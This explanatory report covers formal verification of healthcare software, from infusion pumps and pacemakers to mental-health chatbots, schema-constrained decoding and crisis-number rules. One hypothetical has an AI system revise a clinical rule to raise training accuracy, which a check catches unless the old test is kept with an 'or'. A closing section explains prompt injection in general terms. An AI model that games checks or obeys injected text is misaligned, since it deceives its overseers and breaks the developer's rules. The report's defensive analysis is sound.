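# Formal verification of AI in healthcare software, and its limits for systems that read free text

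## What do formal methods prove, and about which parts of a healthcare language tool?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a computer system must do and proving that it does it. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) recounts that engineers have long applied them to avionics controllers and medical devices, because a rare fault can do great harm. Healthcare software now also includes AI, some of which works on free text. In a mental-health chatbot, for example, the free text is what a person types and what the model writes in reply. Formal methods apply easily to some parts of such a tool and hardly at all to others.

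*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a formal specification as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do". Formal verification proves that a system, or a mathematical model of it, meets a formal specification for every input the specification covers.

Testing establishes less than proof. A tester runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the results with what should happen. Ten thousand passed tests show that the system is correct on those ten thousand inputs, and perhaps support a statistical estimate for similar ones, but they don't settle what happens on the next input, as a proof would. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, took fifteen small neural networks, each built to carry out an exactly stated task, and proved twelve of them correct on every input in a stated domain (one only after they had fixed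 a single constant). The largest domains held 10^16 inputs. Testing them all at a million a second would take about three hundred years, but each proof took a minute of processor time or less, because the method reasons about whole families of inputs at once where it cannot enumerate them. Free text has far more possible inputs, since twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand can form 10^80 different sequences.

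Neither testing nor verification shows whether the requirements are right. Validation checks whether the specified system is what patients and clinicians need. Suppose a developer proves that a chatbot prints 988, the United States crisis line number, whenever a certain flag is on. If a hospital in Lisbon installs the chatbot, the proof is still correct, but the number is useless there. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) formally verified a set of safety rules for mental-health chatbots, but they write that their evidence does not show the resulting safeguard to be clinically well validated.

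### Four techniques

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas containing numbers and other typed values can be satisfied, and gives an example when they can. To prove a rule, an engineer uses the solver to search for a violation. Suppose a rule replaces a chatbot's reply whenever a risk flag is on and the reply has no crisis number. The engineer searches for values under which the flag is on, the number is missing and the reply is still sent. If none exist, the rule holds in every case. If a programmer had mistakenly limited the rule to messages of five words or more, the solver would return a counterexample, such as a four-word message with the flag on and no crisis number in the reply.

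Model checking searches every state of a finite model for violations of a property. The model of a chatbot session might have the states "ordinary talk", "risk flagged", "number shown" and "session closed", with arrows for the permitted moves between them. A model checker follows every path and reports any that runs from "risk flagged" to "session closed" without passing through "number shown". Engineers usually write such properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) names SPIN and NuSMV, two established model checkers.

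In theorem proving, a person builds a proof with software that checks each inference. This takes more human labour than the automatic methods, but it can cover infinitely many cases through induction. For example, if a person proves that a property holds at the start of a conversation and that one more turn never breaks it, then the property holds for conversations of any length. Dantas and colleagues classify Dafny and Coq as theorem-proving tools.

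A runtime monitor is a program that checks a running system's events against a formal specification. It checks only the current conversation and proves nothing about future ones. It can catch a violation only as it occurs, so the designer has to decide what the tool should do then, such as withhold the reply. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) treats monitoring as a complement to worst-case proofs, which are hard to obtain for large systems and need assumptions about the environment.

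The value of a verifier's result depends on whether the verifier is sound and complete. A sound verifier never certifies a false property. A complete verifier can settle every question in its class if given enough time, while an incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown", which is neither a proof nor evidence of a fault. Some neural network verifiers sacrifice soundness for speed. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) describes probabilistic verifiers that return a wrong answer with a small probability, typically 0.01%.

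### The parts of a text-based tool

To see what can be proved about a text-based mental-health tool, it helps to divide the tool into four parts. Input handling receives the message, checks its length and character encoding, and attaches it to the right session. A statistical model processes the text and outputs an assessment, such as "this person may be at risk". Rules then use that assessment to let a reply through, change it or replace it. The fourth part is the generated reply, which comes from a language model in most current tools.

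Lyu and colleagues built a safeguard of this kind, except that its statistical model reads the draft reply as well as the message. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, is a language model with about 70 billion adjustable numbers. It serves as a fact extractor, turning free text into the typed facts that formal rules use. It answers sixteen questions about each exchange, including whether the message mentions lethal means and whether the reply names a medication. A short text-matching program overrides one of the answers, and fixed rules compute the outcome from the sixteen facts. The proof, done with an SMT solver, covers these rules but not the fifteen answers that come from the language model.

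Input handling and rules are ordinary code written by programmers, and formal methods apply to them as they do to other software. The statistical model is a neural network, a long calculation made up mostly of multiplications and additions, whose constants (the weights) come from training on examples. The network represents each piece of text as a vector of numbers called an embedding. Training tends to place sentences of similar meaning near each other, though not reliably. Casadio and colleagues point out that converting sentences to vectors has no inverse because most vectors correspond to no sentence, so a person cannot look at a region of vectors and see which sentences lie in it.

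A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is finished. Dantas and colleagues describe this as statistical pattern matching rather than sound logical inference. A fluent reply is therefore no evidence that the model has followed a rule, even one in its instructions.

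Nobody writes a specification for the part that reads the text because people usually train a network when they cannot state the task exactly. Nobody has a list of conditions that picks out all and only the messages of people at risk, and with such a list an ordinary program would be enough. Engineers choose how the network will learn and from which examples, but they don't write down what it learns, as *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) points out about learned components in cars. Developers therefore treat errors differently in the two fields. According to *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), an output that contradicts the specification counts as a bug in traditional software, while developers of learned models expect an occasional wrong prediction.

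Some neural networks do have specifications. The ones that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified had them because each task was exact to begin with. When a complete specification isn't possible, a partial one may still be. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) defines partial specifications as necessary conditions for correctness. A system that violates one is certainly wrong, though meeting it doesn't rule out other errors.

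### A requirement that is half formal

Here is such a partial specification, and most of the techniques in later sections can be tried on it: if a message expresses risk of suicide, the reply contains a crisis number. With *m* for the message and *r* for the reply, it reads

Risk(*m*) → HasResource(*r*)

The arrow means "if … then". The formula is false only when Risk is true of the message and HasResource is false of the reply.

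Lawmakers have enacted requirements close to this formula. New York's law requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services such as 988 (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). It took effect on November 5, 2025 (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). California's law requires a similar protocol, with a referral "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" (AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, 2025). The formula is stricter than New York's law in that it allows no exception for any message, while the law requires "reasonable efforts".

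HasResource is the easy half to check. Lyu and colleagues count a reply as giving a recognised crisis resource if it contains 988 or 911 as a standalone number. A few lines of code can decide this for any reply, and the result is always the same. The test is exact, but it can misjudge what a reply means. A reply that urges the user to "call a crisis line" fails, although New York's statute mentions a crisis text line and other appropriate services alongside 988. A reply that told the user not to bother with 988 would pass.

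Risk has no such definition. *Suicidal Ideation* (2024), a clinical reference article, reports that the term has no universally accepted definition and that some definitions include planning while others treat it as a separate stage. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* pooled earlier studies and had to sort them into four groups by what each had counted, and most of the studies had not specified the nature of the ideation. Clinic staff interviewed for *Beliefs about and approaches to youth suicide risk screening and triage* relied on whether a young person's ideation was "active", but differed over whether that meant having a plan, having had the thoughts recently, or thinking of killing oneself rather than of death.

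The laws leave key terms undefined. California's law requires operators to measure suicidal ideation by "evidence-based methods" but does not define it. The New York act defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, with or without the intent to die (the wording is in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*). However, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the act does not explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm.

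A developer can adopt a working definition of suicide risk. Volunteers at the crisis-chat service studied in *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection* label a chat as suicide risk when the user directly communicates thoughts of ending their life. Lyu and colleagues also count mentions of lethal means, questions about medication quantities, and certain sudden rises in distress as crisis signals. Someone who asks only how many tablets are in a dangerous dose is at risk under their definition but not under the service's. Their rules also have to count "I can't take it anymore" when it is said about one's life, but not when it is said about a breakup. These rules give a solver a formula to work with, but the questions the fact extractor answers still depend on vague judgments about ordinary language.

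Experts don't reliably agree on the answers either. Two clinicians on that team independently marked whether the crisis-resource rule was relevant to each of 94 messages. They agreed on 80, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.589 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement); on the 19 messages of the pilot it was 0.513. Two raters are a small panel, but in the pilot every disagreement on this rule came from two open questions of definition, one of which was whether self-injury without suicidal intent belongs under it. The Star (2025) reported that the experts who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. Using *m* to stand for a single message is also a choice, since OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be scattered across several.

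A tool that appends the 988 suicide line to every reply satisfies the formula for any definition of Risk, and the proof is trivial. But the tool also gives the number to someone who asks about opening hours. Ruling that out requires a second requirement for messages that do not express risk, which in turn requires a way to identify those messages.

### Two meanings of "precision"

"Precision" has two meanings in work on this subject. Classifier precision is the share of flags that are correct. If a model flags 100 messages and 60 express risk, its classifier precision is 60%. Numerical precision is the exactness of computer arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format called float32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. For the same reason, adding a long list of numbers in a different order can change the total, so a proof that treats a network's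 numbers as exact may fail for the network as it runs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved their results for float32 arithmetic in any order of summation, so their proofs avoid this problem for their small networks. Such a proof would not raise classifier precision, because a network can compute a wrong judgment of risk exactly.

### What a proof is relative to

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as giving a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier AI systems. Every proof holds relative to a specification, a model of the system and assumptions about its inputs. For the crisis-number rule, the specification depends on how someone has defined Risk and HasResource, and a well-formed formula can still omit an exception that the clinicians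 intended. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) raises this danger for machine-written specifications. The model is an encoding of the tool, perhaps of the rules alone, and the running program may differ from it; *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) calls this the gap between the specified and the proven program. The proof also takes its inputs as given, so if the fact extractor reports no risk in a message from someone who is planning suicide, the rules will follow the specification and do nothing.

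## Why do formal methods work on medical software with structured inputs?

The software in an infusion pump takes button presses, sensor signals and numbers such as a dose rate as input, rather than sentences. The meaning of each input is fixed before the pump is switched on. Researchers have been proving properties of such software for years, with useful results and some instructive gaps.

Researchers had good reason to start with infusion pumps. *Toward the model-based development of a GPCA reference implementation* (Lee, 2011) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events linked to these pumps from 2005 through 2009, including serious injuries and deaths. Manufacturers issued 87 recalls in those years. Much of the research concerns patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pumps, which deliver a painkiller at a steady base rate and give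 an extra dose, called a bolus, when the patient presses a button. The FDA released a generic model of such a pump with a hazard analysis and a list of safety requirements, according to the PRECISE Center, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The generic pump is a research prototype, not a device on the market.

### One pump study in detail

Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, translated the FDA's model by hand into the language of UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata. A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks, so its transitions can depend on how long it has been in a state. They modelled the controller, which takes the pump through a self-test, a drug check, dose programming and the infusion. It had more than 50 states and 100 transitions, and reacted to about 50 user events and hardware conditions.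 They left out the component that detects alarm conditions from sensor signals.

One of the FDA's requirements is that no bolus shall be possible during the self-test. In UPPAAL's notation, slightly simplified, it reads

A[ ] !(SelfTestInProgress && BolusRequest)

where A[ ] means "in every state of every possible run" and the exclamation mark means "not". Kim and colleagues also modelled the pump's surroundings, as an automaton that could send any input at any moment. The result therefore holds even for a nurse who presses the buttons in an absurd order.

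The FDA's list had 97 requirements. Kim and colleagues formalised 20 of them, and the model satisfied all 20. They could have formalised another 23, but the model lacked the necessary detail (it did not describe how the pump recalculates the drug left in its reservoir, for example). Another 31, such as a date and time on each log entry, concerned the implementation and had to be checked there. The remaining 23 were too vague or concerned the pump's surroundings. One requires "a clear indication" when the drug library is not in use, without defining "clear".

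Kim and colleagues completed the 20 proofs only after repairing gaps in the FDA's diagrams. The diagrams had timeouts with no times attached, and some steps that wait for the user, such as changing the dose rate, had no timeout at all. As a result, the controller would not have produced the required alert if a user left the pump idle halfway through programming. They added the missing transitions, though they note that the designers may have meant the user interface to handle the alert. Some formulas are also narrower than the written requirements they came from. In the published example, the requirement is that the pump give no bolus while it is alarming, but the formula covers only the alarm for an unknown drug.

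Other teams found faults in the requirements themselves. Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus*, encoded the written requirements of a second, more detailed PCA pump in a logic of events and changing quantities. An automated search then found a violation of a safety property that could give the patient an overdose, and the people who wrote the specification confirmed it. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) describes a check of whether each component of the generic pump's controller could be built to meet its stated requirements. Five of the six components passed, and the check exposed a subtly incorrect requirement for the sixth, which manages the infusion.

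Masci, Ayoub and colleagues (2013) verified a user interface for the generic pump with a theorem prover and generated a working prototype from the same specification. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) studies the T34 syringe driver, a pump widely used outside hospital wards.

### A dose limit with a missing case

The specification that Vašíček and colleagues studied has a rule about overdoses. The pump must refuse a patient's bolus if it would take the volume infused over a set period above a hard limit. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how a solver finds a missing case. It has five typed variables:

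- *g*, a real number of at least 0: the drug given in the last 60 minutes, in mg
- *v*, a real number above 0: the volume of the requested bolus, in mL
- *c*, a real number above 0: the concentration of the drug, in mg/mL
- *L*, a real number above 0: the most the patient may receive in 60 minutes, in mg
- *w*: the person asking, either "patient" or "clinician"

Checking units catches one kind of mistake before anyone runs a solver. If a programmer writes *g* + *v* ≤ *L*, a language that tracks units rejects the line because it adds millilitres to milligrams. The correct sum is *g* + *c*·*v*, because mg/mL times mL gives mg. An SMT solver works on numbers without units and would accept either version.

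The requirement is that the pump delivers a bolus only if the total stays within the limit:

Deliver → *g* + *c*·*v* ≤ *L*

Suppose the programmer had only patients' requests in mind and let every clinician's request through. The pump then delivers when

*w* = clinician, or *g* + *c*·*v* ≤ *L*

The negated requirement is that the pump delivers and the total is above the limit. With the program's own condition in place of "Deliver", the solver receives

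(*w* = clinician, or *g* + *c*·*v* ≤ *L*) and *g* + *c*·*v* > *L*

The solver could return *w* = clinician, *g* = 5 mg, *c* = 1 mg/mL, *v* = 2 mL and *L* = 6 mg. The patient would receive 7 mg in an hour, 1 mg over the limit. Whether this is a fault is a clinical question, since a hospital may want its clinicians to be able to exceed the limit. If the hospital does not want that, the programmer deletes the exception. The solver would then need a total that is both at most *L* and above *L*, which is impossible, so the requirement holds for all values of the five variables.

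The proof still depends on how the engineer described the pump. The formula treats a bolus as instantaneous, but a real PCA pump keeps delivering the base rate while it gives one. For example, a pump might have a base rate of 1 mg an hour and take six minutes to give a bolus. If the pump started less than an hour ago and the bolus brings the calculated total to exactly 6 mg, the patient receives 6.1 mg.

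### Pacemakers, and the wider record

A pacemaker senses the heart's electrical signals and uses them to time its own pulses. In 2007, the manufacturer Boston Scientific released the written specification of an older pacemaker, and research groups used it as a shared challenge problem. The pacemaker's correct behaviour depends on what the heart is doing, so a useful proof also needs a model of the heart.

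*Closing the Loop for Medical CPS*, a set of slides on verified pacemaker software, shows one way to build that model, with both the pacemaker and the heart represented as timed automata. Some of the heart's automata represent points of tissue, which cannot fire again until a recovery time has passed, and others represent the paths between them. A coarse heart model covers many conditions at once, including several dangerous rhythms, but it also allows behaviour that no real heart produces. When the model checker finds a violation, the researchers therefore check whether a real heart could behave that way. If not, they search again with a more detailed heart model, which covers fewer conditions but produces fewer invalid counterexamples.

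Researchers have also applied formal methods to other devices, such as the haemodialysis machine in *Integrating formal methods into medical software development* (Arcaini, Bonfanti and colleagues, 2018). *A systematic literature review of the use of formal methods* (Bonfanti, Gargantini and Mashkoor, 2018) collected research on the modelling, design, development, verification and validation of medical software. The same team's earlier survey, *A Preliminary Systematic Literature Review of the use of Formal Methods* (2016), found 238 papers in one database. About 84 percent of the authors had published on the subject only once, and about half the papers had no citations. The search relied on titles and keywords, so it caught some irrelevant papers and probably missed relevant ones. Even so, the counts suggest that many of the field's contributors are occasional. A case study can show that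 a method found a fault in a particular design, but not how often devices built this way harm patients.

### Languages for clinical guidelines

Hospitals also run software that applies clinical guidelines to patient records. A simple rule might raise an alert when a patient's potassium falls below a threshold. Several languages can express such rules in a form that computers can run. Arden Syntax, one of the earliest, packages each rule as a small module that triggers an action when a condition holds. PROforma describes a guideline as a set of tasks, including decisions, actions and requests for data. GLIF (Guideline Interchange Format) represents a guideline as a flowchart. Clinical Quality Language (CQL) is a typed language that handles conditions about time well, such as "two high readings within a month".

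In all of these, a program can check that a rule is well formed. With typed data, it can also reject a comparison between a potassium level and a date. With a flowchart or task network, it can also check structure, such as whether any patient could reach a given step. None of these checks can determine whether a threshold is medically right, so a rule is still well typed if someone enters 30 where the guideline has 3.0.

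In *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) point out that these languages also cannot check whether a rule relies on the right kind of evidence. Their system, AnFiSA, adds such a check for rules that pick out potentially harmful genetic variants. The comparison below is theirs and omits PROforma.

| | Arden Syntax | GLIF | CQL | AnFiSA |
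|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks syntax | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Checks data types | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Reasons about time | limited | yes | yes | no |
| Traces each decision to a rule | no | limited | limited | yes |
| Checks the kind of evidence | no | no | no | yes |

An AnFiSA rule can carry labels for the purpose of its evidence, the field of knowledge, the biological scale and the method that produced the data. Experts have classified more than 100 variables in the same way. Before a rule runs, a program compares its labels with the variables it uses. The rule passes if every label matches at least one variable:

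for every label *m* there is a variable *v* such that classify(*v*, dimension(*m*)) = value(*m*)

Bouzinier and colleagues imagine an AI system that revises a rule to improve its accuracy on training data. The old rule selects variants that a database lists as disease-causing. Its three labels classify the evidence as clinical, drawn from human genetics, and about a specific variant. The new rule instead uses a computer prediction of damage to a protein. This prediction matches none of the three labels, so the check rejects the change.

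However, the rule would still pass the check if the AI system kept the old test and joined the new one to it with "or", because the old variable still matches every label. Bouzinier and colleagues chose this lenient definition because a strict one would reject too many legitimate rules that mix kinds of evidence. They also propose labels that forbid a kind of evidence, such as ethnicity in decisions about trial enrolment, but have not implemented them. In their demonstration, the rules selected 55 variants from a public benchmark of 5.6 million. They did not measure whether the labels reduce errors, and they call for trials to find out.

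### Conditions behind the successes

All of this work starts from typed inputs. A dose rate reaches the pump as a number, so nobody has to infer it from a paragraph. The number can still be wrong, since a nurse can enter 50 instead of 5. *From Requirements to Code* (Murugesan, Heimdahl and colleagues, 2014) notes that engineers decide whether the proof covers such errors. It must cover them if the requirement refers to the *prescribed* dose, but not if it refers to the *entered* dose. Engineers usually choose the entered dose because the pump's software has no access to what the doctor intended.

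The systems are also small, or engineers can divide them into small parts. Murugesan and colleagues found even the generic pump too large to verify in one piece. They gave each component a contract, verified the components separately, and proved that the contracts together imply the requirements for the whole. Vašíček and colleagues first tried a solver that has to list possible values in advance, but it could handle only a few coarse time steps before it exhausted 64 GB of memory. A solver that reasons about ranges of values did the same work in about five minutes with 50 MB.

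People can also agree on what the words in a requirement mean, though not always at the first attempt. One requirement called for an alarm if the flow rate stayed too high "for more than Y minutes". Murugesan and colleagues noticed that this could mean Y minutes in a row or Y minutes in total. Under the first reading, a pump could run too fast for Y − 1 minutes, return to normal briefly and start again without triggering the alarm. They rewrote the requirement to cover both cases and added a limit on volume. They could resolve the ambiguity this way because flow, volume and time are measurable, which makes them easier to define than suicide risk.

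Finally, programmers write the code to a design, or a tool generates it from one. Kim and colleagues generated C code from their verified model, but had to hand-write the code connecting it to the buttons and the motor. In their experience, separating the pump from its modelled surroundings was the most error-prone part of the work. Processing delays on real hardware can also break timing requirements that the model met, a problem addressed in *Safety-Assured Model-Based Development of Real-Time Embedded Software for the Gpca Infusion Pump*, a dissertation from the same university.

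Murugesan and colleagues found another kind of gap when they ran their generated code on a pump. The software occasionally reported that the drug reservoir had been refilled when nobody had touched it. It stored the remaining volume as an 8-bit number, which can hold only the values 0 to 255, so subtracting 1 from 0 gave 255. Their verification tool could have checked for this error, but they had not used that feature, and none of the safety requirements they had proved covered it.

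A proof can also fail in practice because the device's surroundings differ from the model. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) examines a PCA pump with a backup battery, which must not deliver medicine after a power failure. The pump meets this requirement if the nurse plugs it in, gives the treatment and then unplugs it, but not if someone unplugs it during treatment.

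## What can be guaranteed about free text as it enters and leaves the system?

An infusion pump's software receives a dose rate as a number, while a chatbot receives a string of bytes that may not be readable text. Ordinary code can check and clean a message before the statistical model processes it, and can control the form of the model's output. The guarantees this code provides hold without exception, but they cover only the form of the text, not its meaning.

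### From bytes to a message

Input handling is a chain of steps, and each step relies on what the one before it has established. A typical order is:

| Step | Precondition | What the next component can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the bytes | any bytes, up to a size limit | valid Unicode characters |
| Normalise | valid Unicode characters | one encoding for each character that has several |
| Check the length | normalised text | text that fits into the model's input |
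| Detect the language | text of acceptable length | a label from a fixed list |
| Check typed fields | a value in each required field | the right type and range |
| Route | a result from every check | exactly one destination for each message |

The Unicode standard assigns each character a number, and UTF-8 is the usual rule for storing those numbers as bytes. Some byte sequences are invalid in UTF-8. For example, older software may store the é in "café" as a single byte that UTF-8 does not permit there. A strict decoder rejects the message, while a lenient one inserts a replacement symbol, so the next component receives valid text that differs from what the person typed.

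Normalisation is necessary because Unicode can encode é as a single character or as a plain e followed by an accent. The two look identical on screen, but a simple text search treats them as different. The mild form of normalisation, NFC, gives both the same encoding. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces variants such as the full-width digits "９８８" that some East Asian keyboards produce, so a search for 988 finds them. NFKC is risky in medical text because it turns 10⁶ into 106 and "1½ tablets" into "11⁄2 tablets". A developer who needs NFKC for searching should keep the original text for the model.

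The length check has to count whatever the next component counts. For a language model, that means tokens (words or word fragments), including those in the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. The check also has to come after normalisation, because NFKC can lengthen a text (it expands one Arabic ligature to 18 characters). A program can enforce the limit by rejecting a message that is too long or by cutting it, but cutting can remove important information, such as a mention of pills in the last line of a two-page message about someone's week.

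Language detectors are usually small statistical models, and the only guarantee is that the result will be a language on the detector's list. It may be the wrong one, because "no" is a complete message in English, Spanish and Italian, and many people mix languages. Typed fields, such as country, are more dependable, but a check can confirm only that the country is on the list of accepted values, not that the user is there. None of these steps corrects misspellings, which can change a neural network's assessment.

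Routing sends the message to the model, to a member of staff, or back to the user with an explanation. A complete proof is easy because only four of the checks can fail (normalisation always succeeds), so a program can go through all 16 combinations of results and confirm that each has exactly one destination. Some messages that fail will come from people in crisis, so a careful developer puts a crisis number in the rejection notice too.

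### A questionnaire and a text box

The PHQ-9 is a depression questionnaire with nine items. As Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, in *The PHQ-9*, describe it, each item has a score from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Item 9 asks how often the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. There are 4^9 = 262,144 possible sets of answers. With *a*₁ to *a*₉ for the answers, two requirements on the software are

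total = *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*₉

*a*₉ > 0 → FollowUp

A program can run the scoring code on every possible set of answers in about a second. Because it checks every set, a run that finds no violations proves that the code meets the requirements. Suppose a programmer triggers follow-up only when the total reaches 5, the threshold for mild depression. A patient who answers 1 on item 9 and 0 on everything else would then get no follow-up. The run would list this set of answers and 218 others that break the second requirement. If patients may skip items, each item has a fifth possible value. The number of sets rises to 5^9 = 1,953,125, and the developer has to decide what the total means when an answer is missing.

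*Asynchronous Versus Synchronous Screening for Depression and Suicidality* (Sattler, Dunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind in 33 clinics in California. Patients could fill in the questionnaire online before a visit. A high-risk score immediately brought up crisis resources on the patient's screen and an alert in the clinician's record system. Over seven months, 1,683 patients scored above 0 on item 9.

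A proof about the trigger does not make item 9 a good warning sign. Sattler and colleagues note that the item has little value for predicting acute risk. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 67.9% of the adolescents who attempted suicide within a year had not scored above 0 on it. In *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, Pinna, Galletta and colleagues (2026) softened the item's wording at the request of an ethics committee. The proof about the scores would still hold after such a change, but a score of 1 may no longer mean quite the same thing.

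Suppose the patient types "some nights I think they'd all cope better without me" into a text box. The length limit makes the set of possible messages finite, but the set is still very large, and there is no agreed correct result for each message. On the questionnaire, patients convert their own thoughts into a number and the code only has to handle that number, whereas with the text box a model has to do the conversion. "Some nights" could be a 1 or a 2, and a reader might not count "they'd all cope better without me" as a thought of being better off dead. A chatbot can return to a fixed set of answers by showing item 9 with four buttons, but unless it shows the buttons to everyone, the software has to decide from free text when to show them.

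### Forcing a model's output into a schema

Developers often need a model's output in a form that other software can use. A schema lists the fields of a record and the values each may hold, and JSON is a common text format for such records. A developer can instruct the model to follow the schema, and it usually will. Grammar-constrained decoding ensures that it does. At each step, the program that picks the next token first rules out (masks) every token that would make a valid record impossible.

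*From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the exact rule. Let *x* be the output so far and *L* the set of all complete outputs that fit the grammar. A token *v* remains available if

there is some text *y* such that *x* followed by *v* and *y* is in *L*

and the token that ends the output remains available only if *x* is itself in *L*.

A schema for a patient's medicines might require "status" to be "current" or "stopped". When the model reaches that field, it can choose the tokens "current" and "stopped", or fragments such as "cur", but not "paused". Suppose a clinician writes in the note that the drug is on hold, and the model gives "paused" a probability of 60%, "current" 30% and "stopped" 10%. The program masks "paused" and rescales the other two probabilities to 75% and 25%, so it most likely records the drug as current. That record is valid but wrong, because the schema has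 no value for a drug on hold. Adding the value "unclear" would help, provided the model uses it.

The program follows an automaton so that it can apply the rule without trying every possible continuation. A finite-state machine, which tracks only its position, is enough for a flat record. Lists nested to any depth need a pushdown automaton, which also keeps a stack of the brackets still open. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) compares tools of both kinds. With the method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), models generate text almost as fast as they do without a mask, so speed is no longer much of an obstacle.

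Masking guarantees valid output only "upon termination", as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) puts it. It keeps a valid completion possible at each step, but the model may reach its token limit first, leaving a long medication list cut off in the middle of an entry. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem for structured output in general. Its decoder calculates an upper bound on the tokens needed to finish from each position and discards any choice whose bound exceeds the tokens left. The paper proves that every output the decoder returns is valid, and that it returns one whenever the bound for a complete output is within the token limit at the start. However, a valid medication list could still omit the last two drugs because the decoder closed it early to stay within the limit.

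The decoder itself can contain bugs. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that existing decoders sometimes masked tokens they should have kept, or never finished processing a simple grammar.

### A valid record with the wrong medicine

Suppose a note reads "hydroxyzine 10 mg at night, stopped in May", and the model produces

`{"drug": "hydralazine", "dose_mg": 100, "status": "current"}`

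Hydroxyzine is a sedating antihistamine and hydralazine is a blood-pressure drug. The drug, dose and status are wrong, but every token passed the mask because both names are on the drug list, 100 is a number and "current" is a permitted status.

Errors of this kind occur with real records. In *Customizing Open-Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction across Heterogeneous EHR Systems*, Fei, Turali and colleagues (2025) used constrained decoding to extract prescriptions for opioid addiction from the records of five clinics. They compared the results with 10,369 records that medical professionals had annotated. A program could match the best model's output to 93.4% of these records by patient, date and drug name. Of the matched records, 93.0% agreed with the annotation in every field, so the model extracted about 87% of all the records correctly.

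In some of the failures, a model read "250 g" as 250 tablets a day. Fei and colleagues added checks on units and extreme values, and another rule flags any record in which the daily quantity exceeds the total. With a total of 84 tablets, that rule catches 250 a day but misses 2 a day where the prescription says 3, an error that would stretch 28 days of treatment to 42. One prescription in their data called for two tablets a day but then specified "2 tabs in am and 1 in pm", and the schema accepts either two or three as the daily quantity.

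Negation causes errors too. In *Information Extraction and Summarization for Neurovascular Consultations with GPT-4o*, the model twice listed a drug as current although the report marked it "to be stopped". According to *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, many notes never mention that a patient stopped a drug, so a reader has to infer it from remarks such as "had no effect".

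Two evaluations measured form and content separately. In *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline* (2026), Kirchsteiger, Heiler and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 36 fields from each of ten medication leaflets. They specified the format through instructions rather than by masking invalid tokens, and found no deviations from it. Twenty of the fields had correct content in all ten leaflets, but precautions were correct in only two and interactions in three. The scoring was strict, since one missing item made a whole list wrong.

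*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on general material and found that they followed the schemas almost perfectly. The best model gave exactly the right value for 83.0% of fields in written text and 23.7% in meeting transcripts. These figures probably understate what models can do, because the test counted "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American", and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. The researchers also work for a company whose own model was in the comparison. Even so, schema compliance was a poor guide to whether the values were right.

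### Text that acts as an instruction

A patient might paste in a hospital letter containing an instruction meant for the patient, such as "stop the tablets and ring the ward". Other text can act as an instruction to the model and lead it to break the developer's rules, which security researchers call prompt injection.

No one can write a grammar that admits harmless text and blocks the rest. A grammar sorts strings by their form, and a harmless command can have the same form as a harmful one. The developer's instructions, the conversation and the pasted letter all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which it processes with the same calculation. Whether a sentence changes the model's behaviour depends on the model and the surrounding text. For one fixed model, one fixed context and a length limit, the set of disruptive messages is finite, so a grammar for it exists, but nobody knows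 how to find it, and it would be out of date after the next round of training. A filter that rejected all commands would reject a legitimate letter from the ward that contains instructions, and would still miss a command written as a question or a story.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no such separation. Developers mark the start of each speaker's turn with reserved tokens, and input handling can guarantee that nothing a user types turns into one of them. Training makes a model likely, but not certain, to give the developer's turn priority.

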